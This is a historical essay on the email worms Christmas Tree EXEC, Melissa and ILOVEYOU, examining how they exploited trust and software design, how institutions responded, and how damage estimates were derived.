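# Email worms that spread by exploiting human trust, from ILOVEYOU to AI agents

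## What an email worm is, and the first ones

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer or account to others. An email worm spreads by email. Nearly all the famous ones are mass-mailers, which collect the email addresses they find on a machine and send themselves to those addresses once someone or something runs them. The first to spread widely was Christmas Tree EXEC, a Christmas greeting that circulated on IBM mainframes in December 1987. The most famous, ILOVEYOU, reached much of the world within a day in May 2000. Some worms also have a payload, which is whatever malicious software does besides spreading, such as deleting files or stealing passwords. Christmas Tree EXEC and Melissa, the two best-known email worms before 2000, had almost none.

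A worm can start running on a new machine through an exploit or by getting a person to run it. An exploit uses a software flaw to do something the software's designers meant to prevent. The Morris worm of November 1988 entered Unix machines through flaws in the operating system and in utilities such as the mail program Sendmail. It crashed about 6,200 of them, according to Virus Bulletin (1990), without anyone opening a message. Worms that need a person to run them rely on social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone into doing what an attacker wants. The software then works as intended, running the program with all of the user's permissions. Vendors can patch software flaws, but a patch won't stop people from opening a colleague's mail. Designers can still limit the damage an opened file is able to cause.

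Specialists have never agreed on whether a program that needs a click counts as a worm. A virus usually means a program that inserts copies of itself into other programs or documents and travels when people share them. CERT (1999), the computer emergency center at Carnegie Mellon University, declined to call Melissa a worm because it required user interaction. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), testimony from the auditing office of the US Congress, classed ILOVEYOU as both a virus and a worm. On the broad definition above, Melissa is also both, since it mailed itself to new accounts and infected documents. CERT's narrower usage still reflects a real distinction, because every program of this kind depends on a human decision to get from one copy to the next.

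### Christmas Tree EXEC, December 1987

In the 1980s several linked networks connected IBM mainframes at universities and companies. Users typed commands into an environment called CMS. Sophos' *The Christma Exec network worm* explains that CMS gave each user what looked like a private computer with its own disk space. Users could send each other notes and files, including scripts called EXECs, which CMS would run when a user typed the script's name.

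A student at Clausthal-Zellerfeld in West Germany wrote one of these scripts in REXX, the system's scripting language. According to Virus Bulletin, he later said he had meant it as a Christmas greeting to friends at his university. The message invited recipients to "Let this exec run and enjoy yourself!" A REXX script is plain text, so a cautious user could have read it and found the commands that sent the mail. The student had added a comment to discourage this: "browsing this file is no fun at all just type CHRISTMAS from cms". CMS ignored the extra final letter, so the command ran the file CHRISTMA EXEC.

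The script drew a tree out of asterisks, with good wishes for Christmas and the coming year beside it. It also read two of the user's files, NAMES, which held the addresses of regular correspondents, and NETLOG, a log of past transfers. It sent a copy of itself to every address in them and then erased itself. In *Re: VIRUS WARNING*, posted to an Internet engineering mailing list a week after ILOVEYOU, Bellovin (2000) recalled that most recipients ran the script because the note seemed to come from someone they knew. The note really had come from that person's account, but recipients naturally and wrongly assumed that the person had chosen to send it.

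The first known infection occurred at Clausthal in the early afternoon of December 9. From there the script spread through the European academic network to BITNET, its American counterpart, and into VNet, IBM's internal network. The standstill at IBM almost certainly came on December 11, not December 17 as Virus Bulletin reports. A December 12 news item, reproduced in CompuServe Magazine's *Virus History Timeline* (1990), describes the jam as having happened the day before, and an IBM spokeswoman gave the same date in the Los Angeles Times' *Does Your Computer Have a Virus?* So the script took about two days to get from one German university to IBM installations across the United States.

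Accounts differ on how serious the harm was. One IBM spokesman told the Associated Press that the greeting had jammed computers for up to 90 minutes and forced the company to turn off some links, but had done no permanent damage. Some employees could not stop the drawing once it had started, so they switched off their machines and lost unsaved reports or mail. The spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times called the episode "an inconvenience, really." Steve White, an IBM researcher who watched it happen, remembered it as more serious. In the Time account, an alert over the public address system came too late and the mail system crashed under the number of messages. Company spokespeople had a reason to play down the harm, and the later account may have become more dramatic over the years. Nobody disputes that the script contained no instruction to damage anything and that all the trouble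 came from the quantity of mail.

IBM staff trapped the file the same day, told employees to delete any copy they received, and wrote a program that removed the remaining copies from the system. It must have helped that one company ran the whole network and could give orders to everybody on it.

### Office email in the late 1990s

Within two weeks of the jam, someone had asked whether the same thing could happen on the Internet. Ross Patterson, writing on December 21, 1987, thought this particular program could not spread there because the Internet lacked three things: a large population of machines that could all run the same script, a transfer system that would deliver unsolicited files to users in a form ready to run, and a good source of targets like the NAMES files that almost every CMS user kept. By 1999 ordinary office software met all three conditions. Four days after Melissa appeared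 that year, Frantz (1999) reposted the list in *RE: Re: Melissa won't be at the Mozilla.org party*, with the comment "I am having an irony attack".

Microsoft supplied the common platform. Its Office suite, which includes the word processor Word, took an estimated 89 percent of the revenue in its market in 1997, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1999). Word could run macros, small programs stored inside a document that automate often-used commands. *Hot on the Web* (1999), a computing column, pointed out that most macro languages had full access to the disk so that they could save and back up files, and that a hostile macro could use the same access to erase everything. Macro viruses for Word had existed since 1995, and by 1998 there were more than 1,000 variants for Word and other products. They spread slowly, only as fast as people passed documents around.

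Attachments met the second condition. An attachment is a file sent with an email, and the recipient can open it with a click or two, even if they didn't ask for it. Office workers emailed each other Word documents throughout the day, so one more didn't stand out.

The addresses were in Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program. Besides the user's own address book, Outlook could show lists shared across a company, and a single entry in such a list might be a mailing list with hundreds of members. Outlook also had an interface, meant for automating office work, that let other programs control it. A macro in a Word document could use it to read the address book, compose a message, attach a file and send it without the user touching Outlook. Microsoft (2001) later identified this interface as the way email viruses forwarded themselves. In 1999 Outlook did not prompt the user when an outside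 program tried to read the address book or send mail on the user's behalf, and Microsoft added such a prompt only after ILOVEYOU.

Each of these functions was useful and customers wanted it, so none was a flaw in the way that the holes the Morris worm exploited were. In written testimony to Congress after Melissa, the computer scientist Peter Neumann described the danger as one of "unanticipated combinations of features that may seem separately desirable" (Neumann (1999), *Computer-Communications Security Risks*).

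### Melissa, March 1999

On March 26, 1999, David L. Smith of New Jersey used a stolen America Online account to post a Word document containing Melissa to the newsgroup alt.sex, with a message promising passcodes to pornographic websites (U.S. Department of Justice, *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison*, 2002). The post drew the first victims, and the document then spread by email under the name of whoever had just opened it. Those emails used a different lure, the one that made Melissa famous.

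The subject line was "Important Message From" followed by the sender's full name. The text was "Here is that document you asked for ... don't show anyone else ;-)". The standard advice, which CERT repeated after the outbreak, was to be wary of unsolicited documents, but the message presented its attachment as one the recipient had requested. Someone who remembered no such request might still open it to find out what the sender meant.

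An advisory from CERT (1999) sets out what happened next. If the user opened the document in Word 97 or Word 2000 and allowed macros to run, the macro

1. lowered Word's security settings, so that later macros would run without a warning;
2. looked in the Windows registry, where programs keep their settings, for a marker with the text "... by Kwyjibo", which would mean that it had already done its mailing on this machine;
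3. if it found no marker, mailed the infected document to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book the user could read, and then set the marker;
4. infected Word's default template, so that documents the user created afterwards would contain the macro too.

As a joke, the payload typed a line about a Scrabble score, borrowed from *The Simpsons*, into the open document if the minute of the hour matched the day of the month. The fourth step had a more serious side effect. Because the user's own documents now contained the macro, Melissa could mail one of them instead of the original and leak confidential text to 50 people. CERT found no new vulnerability in any of these steps.

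Melissa could send considerably more than the 50 messages per victim that news reports often gave. Braaten (1999), who had read the code, pointed out in *Re: Melissa Macro Virus* that the limit applied to each address list separately, so if a company's mail server offered several lists, Melissa would send 50 messages for each. If one of the 50 entries was a mailing list, every member received a copy. In theory, one opened document leads to 50 messages, then 2,500, then 125,000. Real growth was slower because many people did not open the attachment or lacked the right versions of Word and Outlook, and because colleagues' address books overlap.

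It was still very fast by the standards of the time. CERT received its first reports at about two in the afternoon, US Eastern time, on Friday, March 26. By Monday it knew of more than 300 affected organizations and more than 100,000 affected computers. These figures include only cases reported directly to CERT, so the true totals were probably higher. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes, about 12 a second. At 50 messages per victim, 640 people opening the document would have been enough to send that many copies, and fewer if mailing lists were involved. A mass-mailer can therefore overwhelm an organization even when most of the staff behave sensibly.

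Almost all the harm was to mail servers. Some sites took their mail systems off-line, and the Veterans Health Administration alone received 750,000 Melissa messages. Microsoft limited its email transmissions, though a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the company had suffered no problems. The US government never learned how badly it had been hit. In a letter to Congress that June, GAO (1999) could give only CERT's totals, which did not count federal agencies separately.

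Administrators contained the outbreak mainly by filtering. The subject line was always the same apart from the name, so a mail server could recognize the message and discard it before anyone saw it. It also helped that the weekend kept most office workers away from their inboxes. Within days CERT's advisory linked to instructions for the common server programs and to antivirus updates. CERT warned that filtering was a stopgap that would fail as soon as the pattern changed. Variants that got past security software were already appearing, and in May CERT had reports of infected documents that someone had renamed to end in .rtf. Scanners skipped .rtf files by default because that text format cannot contain macros.

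Police arrested Smith on April 1, six days after the posting, on a tip from America Online. The FBI has put the cost of cleanup and repairs at $80 million, and Smith acknowledged more than that amount in damage in his plea agreement. To collect damage figures for the prosecution, the FBI (1999) instructed field offices in an internal memo to ask victims for "their best calculation" in dollars, which could include lost productivity, missed business opportunities and diminished profits. The $80 million probably rests on responses of this sort, in which case much of it consists of victims' estimates. In May 2002 a federal judge sentenced Smith to 20 months in prison and a $5,000 fine. The sentencing guidelines range was 46 to 57 months, but the government asked for less because Smith had cooperated in other investigations.

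### What was known before May 2000

By the spring of 1999, two outbreaks just over eleven years apart had generated enough mail to stop servers, with no destructive payload. The evidence for this is solid. Both also seem to have spread because people opened messages from someone they knew, but the evidence for that is thinner than the confident statements of the time suggest. Bellovin wrote that most users had run the Christmas card, and *Hot on the Web* attributed Melissa's success to recipients' belief that someone they trusted had written to them, but neither had counted how many people opened the message or checked whether fewer would have opened the same message from a stranger.

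There was less agreement about the remedy. Virus Bulletin had concluded from the Christmas card that network users needed educating about unfamiliar programs, "however intriguing" the name or instructions might be. GAO found some support for this in press reports that organizations that had trained and warned their staff came through Melissa much better than others. At a House hearing on April 15, 1999, other witnesses faulted the technology. Richard Pethia of CERT called for "fundamental changes to the way technology is developed, packaged and used," according to Nextgov's *'Melissa' a sign of problems to come, panelists told* (1999). Neumann blamed an operating system that let any program reach everything the user could reach, and an email system that did not authenticate senders.

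The argument about compartments fits both cases well. The argument about authentication fits less well, because Melissa's messages came from the accounts they named. A check on the sending account would have confirmed the recipient's mistaken belief that the account's owner had sent the message. Exposing the macro would have required a stricter check, such as a signature that the sender had to approve for each message.

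Keith Rhodes, GAO's technical director for computers, told the same hearing that the next virus would probably spread faster, do more damage and be harder to detect. When ILOVEYOU arrived just over a year later, a script on a Windows machine could still read the Outlook address book and send mail through Outlook without the user's approval.

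## How ILOVEYOU worked

On May 4, 2000, office workers around the world received an email with the subject line ILOVEYOU. The body was one sentence, "kindly check the attached LOVELETTER coming from me", and the attachment was named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.VBS. As with the Christmas card and Melissa, the message came from the account of someone who had already run the program. CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon's emergency center, noted that evening in *CERT Advisory CA-2000-04 Love Letter Worm* (2000) that recipients would probably recognize the sender.

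The message could seem implausible even when it came from a familiar sender. Mort Hoffman and everyone else at the security firm Baltimore Technologies received it from the human resources department, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Global computer virus highlights the annoying side of Internet Age* (2000). Some people opened it out of curiosity, and others hardly looked at it first. One early victim in Time's *It came. It flattered. It wreaked havoc on the Internet* had not even read the subject line. Address books also contain near-strangers. In Computerworld's *Don't put all your apps in one basket*, the columnist deleted two copies from people whose names he did not recognize.

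The attachment's name helped deceive recipients. Windows uses a file's extension, the letters after the last dot, to decide how to open it. A .txt file holds harmless plain text, while a .vbs file is a program in VBScript, a Microsoft scripting language. By default, Windows hid the extensions of file types it recognized, so many recipients saw LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs as LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT. According to CERT/CC's *Exploitation of Hidden File Extensions* (2000), ILOVEYOU was the first major attack to exploit that setting. Few office workers would have known what .vbs meant even if they had seen it.

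The recipient then only had to double-click the attachment. Accounts conflict on whether Outlook gave any warning first. Ducklin (2020), in *ILOVEYOU*, a retrospective for the security company Sophos, recalls that Outlook ran attached scripts right away. A Microsoft spokesman told Computerworld that, by default, a dialogue box first asked the user whether to open the file. Both may be right, for different versions and settings. FitzGerald (2000), who analyzed the worm for the journal Virus Bulletin, suspected that most mail programs gave less warning about attachments than Word gave about macros. Even if a warning appeared, a recipient who mistook the attachment for a text file had little reason to heed it.

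### What the script did

The double-click started the Windows Scripting Host, the component of Windows that runs scripts. The script was about ten kilobytes long. Five days after the outbreak began, Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the University of California at Davis, went through it routine by routine in *Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm* (2000). His account and FitzGerald's agree on nearly everything important.

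The script first saved three copies of itself in Windows' own folders. Two of them, MSKernel32.vbs and Win32DLL.vbs, had names that resemble those of real system files, and Bishop expected a cursory search to miss them. The script then changed the Windows registry so that these two would run every time the computer started. It also removed any time limit on scripts, which could otherwise have cut off a long mailing.

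The script sent mail through the same Outlook interface as Melissa. Melissa had addressed a single message to the first 50 entries in each address list, while ILOVEYOU sent a separate message to every entry in every list. In a company with 5,000 people in its shared directory, one double-click could produce 5,000 messages. FitzGerald thought this difference might explain why ILOVEYOU seemed to strain mail servers more.

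The script recorded each address in the registry after writing to it, so that nobody received a second copy from the same machine. It ran again at every startup, so it could still reach contacts the user had added since the last run. Bishop calculated that the registry needed room for at least *m* + *n* + 4 new entries, where *m* is the number of address lists and *n* is the number of different addresses in them. One list of 5,000 names would require at least 5,005 entries. Bishop warned that overflowing the registry could crash programs or the whole system.

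Bishop also found a bug in the mailing routine. The script mailed a list only if it had more entries than the number stored on the previous run. On the first run there was no stored number, and the script used 1 when it should have used 0. A list with one entry therefore never passed the test, and the person on it received nothing. The script would also have missed a new contact if the user had deleted another, because the total stayed the same. Neither case can have slowed the worm much.

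After sending the emails, the script searched all hard disks and network drives for certain types of file. It replaced JPEG pictures, web style sheets and several kinds of script with copies of itself. THIS.JPG became THIS.JPG.VBS, which still looked like THIS.JPG when file extensions were hidden. The script also hid MP3 music files and put a copy of itself beside each one under almost the same name. Many early reports said that it had deleted the MP3s, but they were undamaged. FitzGerald describes panicked users running the worm over and over by double-clicking what looked like their "lost" music. On a shared drive, a colleague who had never received the email could also click a copy and run the worm, which gave it a second way to spread.

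The worm spread in a third way through Internet Relay Chat, a popular system for group conversations. If the script found the chat program mIRC, it gave mIRC new startup instructions that made it send a web page containing the worm to people who joined a channel the victim was in. The page asked them to press "Yes" to enable ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let web pages run programs on the reader's computer, so this method also needed someone to agree. Comments in the startup instructions, signed with the name of mIRC's author, warned that editing the instructions would cause trouble in Windows. The student who wrote the Christmas card had similarly discouraged curious readers in 1987.

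The script's last function was to fetch a program that stole passwords. It changed the start page of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, to one of four addresses at a Philippine internet provider. All four led to a file called WIN-BUGSFIX.exe, a name that suggested a repair for Windows. When the victim next opened the browser, it would offer to save or run the file. If run, the program emailed user names and passwords stored on the machine to an account in the Philippines. This seldom happened, because the provider removed the files early in the outbreak.

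Bishop concluded that the worm "did not apply any new techniques, and could have done far more damage." He was nearly right about the techniques. Melissa had already mailed itself through Outlook, and FitzGerald considered the file-overwriting trivial, but the hidden extension was new in an attack of this size. Bishop's point about damage is hard to dispute, because the script left Word documents and spreadsheets alone, and most offices would have missed those more than pictures. He did not publish his full annotated version of the code, because an attacker could have made something "far nastier" by changing only the password stealer and the payload.

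### What its author wanted

Onel de Guzman, a computer science student in Manila, became a suspect within days, but he was never prosecuted and did not publicly admit to writing the worm for almost twenty years. In April 2019 the journalist Geoff White found him at a phone repair stall in a Manila shopping mall. De Guzman told him that he could not afford internet access, so he wrote a program to steal the passwords that dial-up customers paid for, White reported in BBC News' *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*. De Guzman said he sent it at first only to Filipinos he met in chat rooms, because he could only use passwords that worked in his area.

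In spring 2000 he added the function that mailed the program to a victim's contacts, and he looked for a title that would tempt people anywhere. He told White that he chose a love letter because "many people want a boyfriend, they want each other, they want love". He then sent the worm to someone in Singapore and went out drinking with a friend, according to Computer Weekly's *Revealed*, White's longer version of the story.

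Independent evidence supports de Guzman's account of wanting passwords. Before the outbreak, he had proposed a password-stealing program to his college as a study project, and Ducklin quotes the lecturer's reply that "we do not produce BURGLARS." But passwords from abroad were no use to him, as White pointed out in WHYY's *‘ILOVEYOU’*, so a wish for free access does not explain why he let the program leave Manila. He told White he was surprised that it reached Europe and the United States. That fits poorly with a first victim in Singapore and a title chosen to appeal to people everywhere, though he may not have foreseen how quickly infections would multiply.

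De Guzman's guess about love also gets more credit than the evidence supports. Nobody tested the original worm with a duller subject line. *The power of Love* (Robles, 2000), a column published in Manila that month, contrasted the love note with earlier lures such as "URGENT: OPEN AT ONCE" and called it brilliant social engineering. But within days copycats had replaced the love letter with a joke or a false invoice, and Bishop called the invoice "a very successful idea."

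### Whether it needed an exploit

Salon's *Love bites* (2000), published on the day of the outbreak, reported that the worm "exploits a security hole" in Outlook. De Guzman told White that the mailing function used a flaw in Windows 95. Neither Bishop nor FitzGerald describes any such flaw. In their analyses, each of the worm's steps uses a function that Microsoft provided for ordinary purposes, such as running a script, changing a setting, reading an address list or sending a message. Bishop's formal term for such a program was a "discretionary Trojan horse", roughly, one that does harm using its user's legitimate permissions.

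Rumors also spread that the worm could run without a click. Computerworld's columnist reported that a local user said he had only opened the message, and suggested that Outlook's preview might be enough. FitzGerald, who had samples of the code, said the victim had to deliberately run the attachment or the page that arrived by chat. Microsoft told the columnist that scripts would start by themselves only if the user had chosen a "low" security setting. Even if the local user remembered correctly, the likely cause was that setting rather than a flaw.

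So the claim that ILOVEYOU needed no exploit is correct, but it makes the software sound more neutral than it was. The worm relied on several choices that Microsoft had made for its customers:

- Windows hid the extension that would have identified the attachment as a program.
- A double-click ran a script just as readily as it opened a document.
- Outlook let any script read the address book and send mail without asking the user.
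- On most of these machines, any program the user started could write to the system folders and arrange to run at startup.

The hidden extension came closest to being a flaw. Microsoft presumably hid extensions to spare people a technical detail, but CERT/CC argued that users need to see a file's full name to make informed security decisions. Because the visible name ended in ".TXT", even a recipient who knew the standard advice about programs and documents could have concluded that this attachment was safe.

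### Users or design

From the start, Microsoft placed responsibility on users and hackers. In *Microsoft lambasted over Love Bug*, Leyden (2000) quoted a spokeswoman who said that users were ultimately responsible for security and that the company could not answer for "technology terrorists" who abused its features. Lisa Gurry, an Office product manager, said in *Microsoft's Outlook* (Berinato, Fisher and Holland, 2000) that customers had asked for scripting because it made the software more flexible. Steven Sinofsky, the senior vice president in charge of Office, blamed hackers, but in an interview that Microsoft (2000) published on June 8 he added that the worm wouldn't have spread "if folks hadn't opened up the attachment".

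Critics thought Microsoft had had plenty of warning. The research company Gartner called Microsoft's attitude to security "too permissive", according to Leyden. In February 1997 a Gartner executive had advised against unrestricted use of Microsoft's email software until Microsoft built "containment areas with a restrictive default security policy". Writing on May 15, less than two weeks after the outbreak, the columnist Scott Bradner (2000) blamed "silly design decisions" and noted that people had turned Microsoft's helpful features against its customers many times before.

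Outlook's design explains the scale of the outbreak much better than users' carelessness does. The worm depended on people opening the attachment, as Sinofsky said, but each victim decided only to look at a letter, not to write to everyone they knew. Sinofsky acknowledged in the same interview that people usually have no idea they are passing such a worm on. If Outlook had required the user's approval before a script could send mail, an employee who opened the attachment would have lost only some files. Because it did not, the worm also went to everyone in the employee's address book.

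Microsoft had two better arguments. The first was that removing scripting would not have solved the problem, because the worm's author could have used an ordinary program file instead. That is true, and worms of the following years spread without scripts and sent mail without Outlook's help, but it does not justify leaving the address book open to every program. The second was that a software maker cannot know what virus writers will attack next. In this case Microsoft could have known, because Melissa had used the same address lists and interface thirteen months earlier. On May 15 Microsoft announced restrictions on both, while insisting, as BBC News reported, that it was limiting functions and not closing a security hole.

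Such restrictions could have hurt customers, because organizations and partner companies had, by Microsoft's count, built thousands of custom solutions that relied on Outlook's openness to other programs. Bishop took this drawback seriously when he considered possible defenses. One defense was to treat everything that arrives by email as data, which the computer will not run unless a trusted user allows it. He saw that this would have failed, because the recipients had given that permission by double-clicking.

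Bishop had more hope for a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can access only a short list of files and other programs. An attachment running inside one could not have accessed the address book or the registry. But some legitimate programs, such as software updates, need more access. Bishop proposed granting exceptions only as far as a program's digital signature justified, and none to unsigned programs. This would have stopped ILOVEYOU without requiring anyone to be suspicious of a colleague, although somebody would still have had to decide which signers to trust.

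### Macintosh and Unix

Gurry also argued that people could write viruses for any system. Bishop, who had no product to defend, largely agreed with Microsoft on this, although the ILOVEYOU script itself would have done little on other systems. The Macintosh had no registry, so the script could not have set itself to restart or recorded which people it had already emailed. Unless the user opened the attachment from Microsoft's mail program or browser, the Macintosh would have asked which program to use, and few people would have picked one that could run the script. Unix systems had nothing that could run Visual Basic, so the attachment would have appeared as a page of text.

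However, someone could have written an equivalent worm for the Macintosh or Unix. The Macintosh had AppleScript, a scripting language with many of the same features as Visual Basic. Unix had several suitable languages, including Perl and the command shell, and a program in any of them could read the address files of common mail programs. Without administrator rights, a Unix worm could not make itself start with the machine, but it could add itself to the files that run whenever the user logs in. Bishop concluded that such a worm could be just as virulent on these systems and do at least as much damage.

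The Christmas card of 1987 supports his view that such a worm was possible without Microsoft software, since it had done all this on IBM mainframes. It is more doubtful that such a worm would have spread as widely on the Macintosh or Unix machines of 2000. The security site attrition.org, in a comment added to its copy of the article by Berinato and colleagues, objected that every system can run scripts but that Microsoft made it exceptionally easy. Unix users also had many different mail programs, and a worm's author would have had to allow for each.

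Most offices shared one platform, as the mainframe users of 1987 had. The day after the outbreak, Carey Nachenberg of the antivirus company Symantec said in ZDNet's *Outlook vulnerability feeds MS flames* (2000) that when over 90 percent of the world's computers run the same software, they become "extremely vulnerable to attack".

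## The ILOVEYOU outbreak: speed, cost and response

ILOVEYOU spread westward with the working day. On Thursday, May 4, 2000, it moved through offices in East Asia while most Americans were asleep, reached Europe as people there sat down at their desks, and filled American inboxes before many of their owners got to work. GAO reconstructed the American side of the day for a Senate hearing two weeks later. NANOG's *Time line for love bug alerts* (2000), a posting to a mailing list for network engineers, adds the public warnings, and Time adds the work of the antivirus companies. In US Eastern time, the main events were these:

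| Time, May 4 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:41 a.m. | F-Secure, an antivirus company near Helsinki, gets a sample from its Norwegian office |
| 3:00 a.m. | The financial industry's information-sharing center alerts its members |
| 5:45 a.m. | Someone in private industry tells the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center |
| 6:40 a.m. | One of the armed services alerts the Defense Department's network task force |
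| 7:45 a.m. | The FBI center tells FedCIRC, the response center for civilian agencies, which starts phoning and faxing them |
| 8:54 a.m. | The Associated Press publishes a story from Hong Kong |
| 11:00 a.m. | The FBI center posts a public alert |
| 6:00 p.m. | CERT has more than 400 reports, covering over 420,000 computers |
| 9:30 p.m. | CERT posts its full advisory |
| 10:00 p.m. | The FBI center posts advice on dealing with the worm |

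According to Time, one of the earliest victims was an office worker in Hong Kong who opened the attachment at about 4 p.m. (4 a.m. in New York). The worm was already in Europe by then, since the sample had reached Helsinki more than an hour earlier.

### Why the warnings came late

The FBI center was responsible for warning government and industry about attacks on computer networks. After the call at 5:45 a.m., it spent two hours trying to confirm the report. Its officials told GAO that antivirus companies identified 20 to 30 new viruses every day, and that most were fairly harmless or could be stopped by existing software. The center found nothing in intelligence, military or police sources, and a single mention in public sources. At 7:40, two Defense Department sources told the center that the worm was spreading through the department.

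That caution is understandable, but it explains only part of the delay. Antivirus researchers had traced the worm to a website at a Philippine internet provider by 4:30 a.m., according to Time, so a call to one of their companies might have settled the matter. After the confirmation at 7:40, the center also took more than three hours to post a public alert, which was a single paragraph. *Social aspects of the Love Bug virus* (Martin, 2000) summarizes the alert as telling readers to delete mail with the subject "ILOVEYOU" and saying that antivirus companies were working on the problem.

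GAO asked 20 federal agencies how they had first learned of the worm. Only two heard from FedCIRC, while twelve heard from their own users, three from vendors, two from the news and one from colleagues in Europe.

Many warnings failed because they went out by email. FedCIRC's director, Dave Jarrell, said in Nextgov's *Security sentries late on Love alert* (2000) that mail servers hit by the worm had not responded, so his staff often had to phone or fax. FORSCOM's *"ILOVEYOU" Virus Lessons Learned Report*, an internal review by the US Army Forces Command, describes the same problem. Some of the command's own security staff heard about the worm from a local radio station on their way to work. By 7:55 a.m. the headquarters mail server was overloaded and technicians took it offline. This stopped the worm at the letter D in a directory of 50,000 people, but it also meant they had to warn the other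 bases by phone and fax. NANOG's posting compares this with the Morris worm of 1988, when people who disconnected from the Internet could not get the fix.

An early warning helped AT&T but did not keep the worm out. Colleagues in England and Germany warned the company, and its security staff in New Jersey were at work by 6 a.m. The worm still infected about 100 desktop machines there within hours, and technicians had to discard more than 2 million messages.

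### Faster than Melissa

By the end of the first working day, CERT had received reports of ILOVEYOU on about four times as many computers as it had counted for Melissa over a whole weekend. The Veterans Health Administration received 7 million copies in six days, more than nine times as many as during the entire Melissa episode. Other comparisons are less precise. Time reported that ILOVEYOU circled the world in two hours and Melissa in six, while FORSCOM says that ILOVEYOU spread "about 15 times faster", without explaining how the speed was measured.

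GAO gave two convincing reasons for the difference. ILOVEYOU arrived during the working week and Melissa just before a weekend, and ILOVEYOU lacked Melissa's limit of 50 entries. When CERT first heard of Melissa, it was already Friday evening in Europe and Saturday in Asia. With ILOVEYOU, offices in each region were opening just as victims in the previous region were mailing them. Because the worms differed in both respects, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

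### What it damaged

The fullest record of the harm comes from the federal agencies GAO interviewed. The Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million copies of the worm. Some of its offices lost email for a few hours and others for as long as six days. One official told GAO that if a biological outbreak had occurred at the same time, "the health and stability of the Nation would have been compromised".

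The number of messages an agency received did not reliably indicate how much work recovery would take. The Veterans Health Administration, which received 7 million copies, needed about 240 hours of staff time. The Department of Labor needed more than 2,800 hours, including 1,200 worked by contractors. At the Department of Energy, 10 to 20 percent of machines nationwide needed cleaning. NASA found at least 1,000 damaged files and could not restore all of them from backups. The Social Security Administration took five days to remove the worm completely.

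The outbreak mostly disrupted email. According to FCW's *Agencies find LOVE stinks* (2000), the Energy Department reported slow outside mail but no interruption of its mission-critical systems, and NASA and the Department of Transportation told reporters that their own mission-critical systems were undamaged. The Census Bureau, in the middle of its once-a-decade count, kept the data on a mainframe with no outside email. GAO concluded that key government services had remained largely operational, according to the fuller text of its testimony in USIS Washington File's *GAO Official on Impact of "I Love You" Virus* (2000).

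The military's first account understated the worm's reach. In Route Fifty's *Love Bug bites DOD—but not too painfully* (2000), a task force spokesman called the worm "a minor inconvenience" and defense officials said it had reached no classified systems. Five days later, GAO told a House hearing that the worm had penetrated some classified systems. Time put the number at four email systems.

Some private losses were permanent. The Hamburg newspaper Abendblatt lost 2,000 pictures from its digital archive to the worm, and ScanPix, a Norwegian photo agency, lost at least 4,500.

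Seven of GAO's 20 agencies escaped widespread infection, which GAO attributed largely to their using email software other than Outlook. The Interior Department offers a closer comparison because its eight bureaus belonged to the same department. FCW reports that the worm mainly hit the only bureau that did not use Lotus Notes, a rival mail program. According to GCN's *Love Bug took a bite out of agencies' e-mail systems* (2000), the House shut down its email, while the worm spread little in the Senate, which used Lotus cc:Mail. Senate staff had also received an early warning, so the software may not fully explain the difference there. But it would be odd if Lotus users happened to be more careful in every case.

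### Where the big numbers came from

Retrospectives often say that ILOVEYOU infected 45 or 50 million computers and cost $10 billion or more. These figures go back to estimates that two companies gave reporters in the first days of the outbreak.

The low estimate came from ICSA.net, a security company. It said the worm had infected more than a million computers by 9 a.m. Eastern time on May 4 and had caused more than $100 million in damage, or about $100 per computer, as Computerworld's *Love Letter Worm Rated Most Damaging Ever* (2000) reports. ICSA.net expected the total damage to exceed $1 billion.

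The high estimate came from Computer Economics, a California research firm. On May 5 one of its analysts, Samir Bhavnani, explained the method to Ruston (2000), in *Computer Virus Impact*, a Voice of America report. About 45 million people had received the email, he said. The firm assumed that half of them had suffered a significant delay and that the typical cost was $100 per user. This gives

45 million × ½ × $100 = $2.25 billion,

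which matches the "more than two billion" that the firm reported for the first day. The $10 billion was a projection for the whole first week. Even at $100 for every one of the 45 million recipients, the total would have been only $4.5 billion, so the projection required the worm to keep causing damage at a high rate for days.

Martin, a security specialist, followed the firm's statements through May. On May 5 the firm expected damage to reach as much as $10 billion by May 10 and to grow by $1 billion a day. On May 10 it put the damage at $6.7 billion. By May 27 an Associated Press story was again giving estimates of "up to $10 billion", with no source. Martin doubted that anyone could monitor so many machines, but he too treated the 45 million recipients as 45 million infected computers.

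Later writers have repeated that mistake or made it worse. Spivack (2025), in *'ILOVEYOU'*, an anniversary article for History, says the worm reached over 45 million computers in 24 hours. Other accounts say it took ten days to reach a similar number. Zurier (2020), in *It Was 20 Years Ago Today*, puts the total at about 50 million systems and the repair bill at more than $15 billion.

Computer Economics later estimated the cost of ILOVEYOU at $8.75 billion in *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002). A table in that report lists Melissa at $1.1 billion, nearly 14 times the FBI's $80 million, although the firm's figure is a worldwide estimate. Critics in the antivirus industry called the firm's annual totals a "guesstimate", according to Leyden's *Lies, damned lies and anti-virus statistics* (2002).

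GAO cited loss estimates from $100 million to over $10 billion but said it had no basis for commenting on the overall loss, because lost productivity and lost business are hard to measure and companies seldom disclose everything. The range is also less meaningful than it looks, because its lower end appears to be ICSA.net's figure for a single morning and its upper end a forecast for a week.

Some figures do come from counts. By the afternoon of May 8, CERT/CC (2000) had received reports from more than 650 sites, covering over 500,000 affected systems in total. That total excludes sites that did not report, and CERT/CC did not say whether a system had to have run the worm to count as affected.

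A survey gives a better idea of how many people opened the attachment. Pew Research Center's *The Love Bug* (2000) describes interviews with a random sample of American adults between May 5 and 14, including 357 email users. Fifteen percent of the email users said they had received the message and 4 percent said they had opened the file, which Pew converted into about 12 million recipients and more than 3 million infections. The 4 percent represents only about 14 people, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 2 to 6 percent, or roughly 1.7 to 5 million Americans. Some respondents also may not have known what they had opened. Pew's result makes 45 million recipients worldwide believable, but only about a quarter of the recipients in the survey had opened the file. At that rate, 45 million recipients would mean about 11 million infections, which makes a figure of 45 million infections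 very hard to believe.

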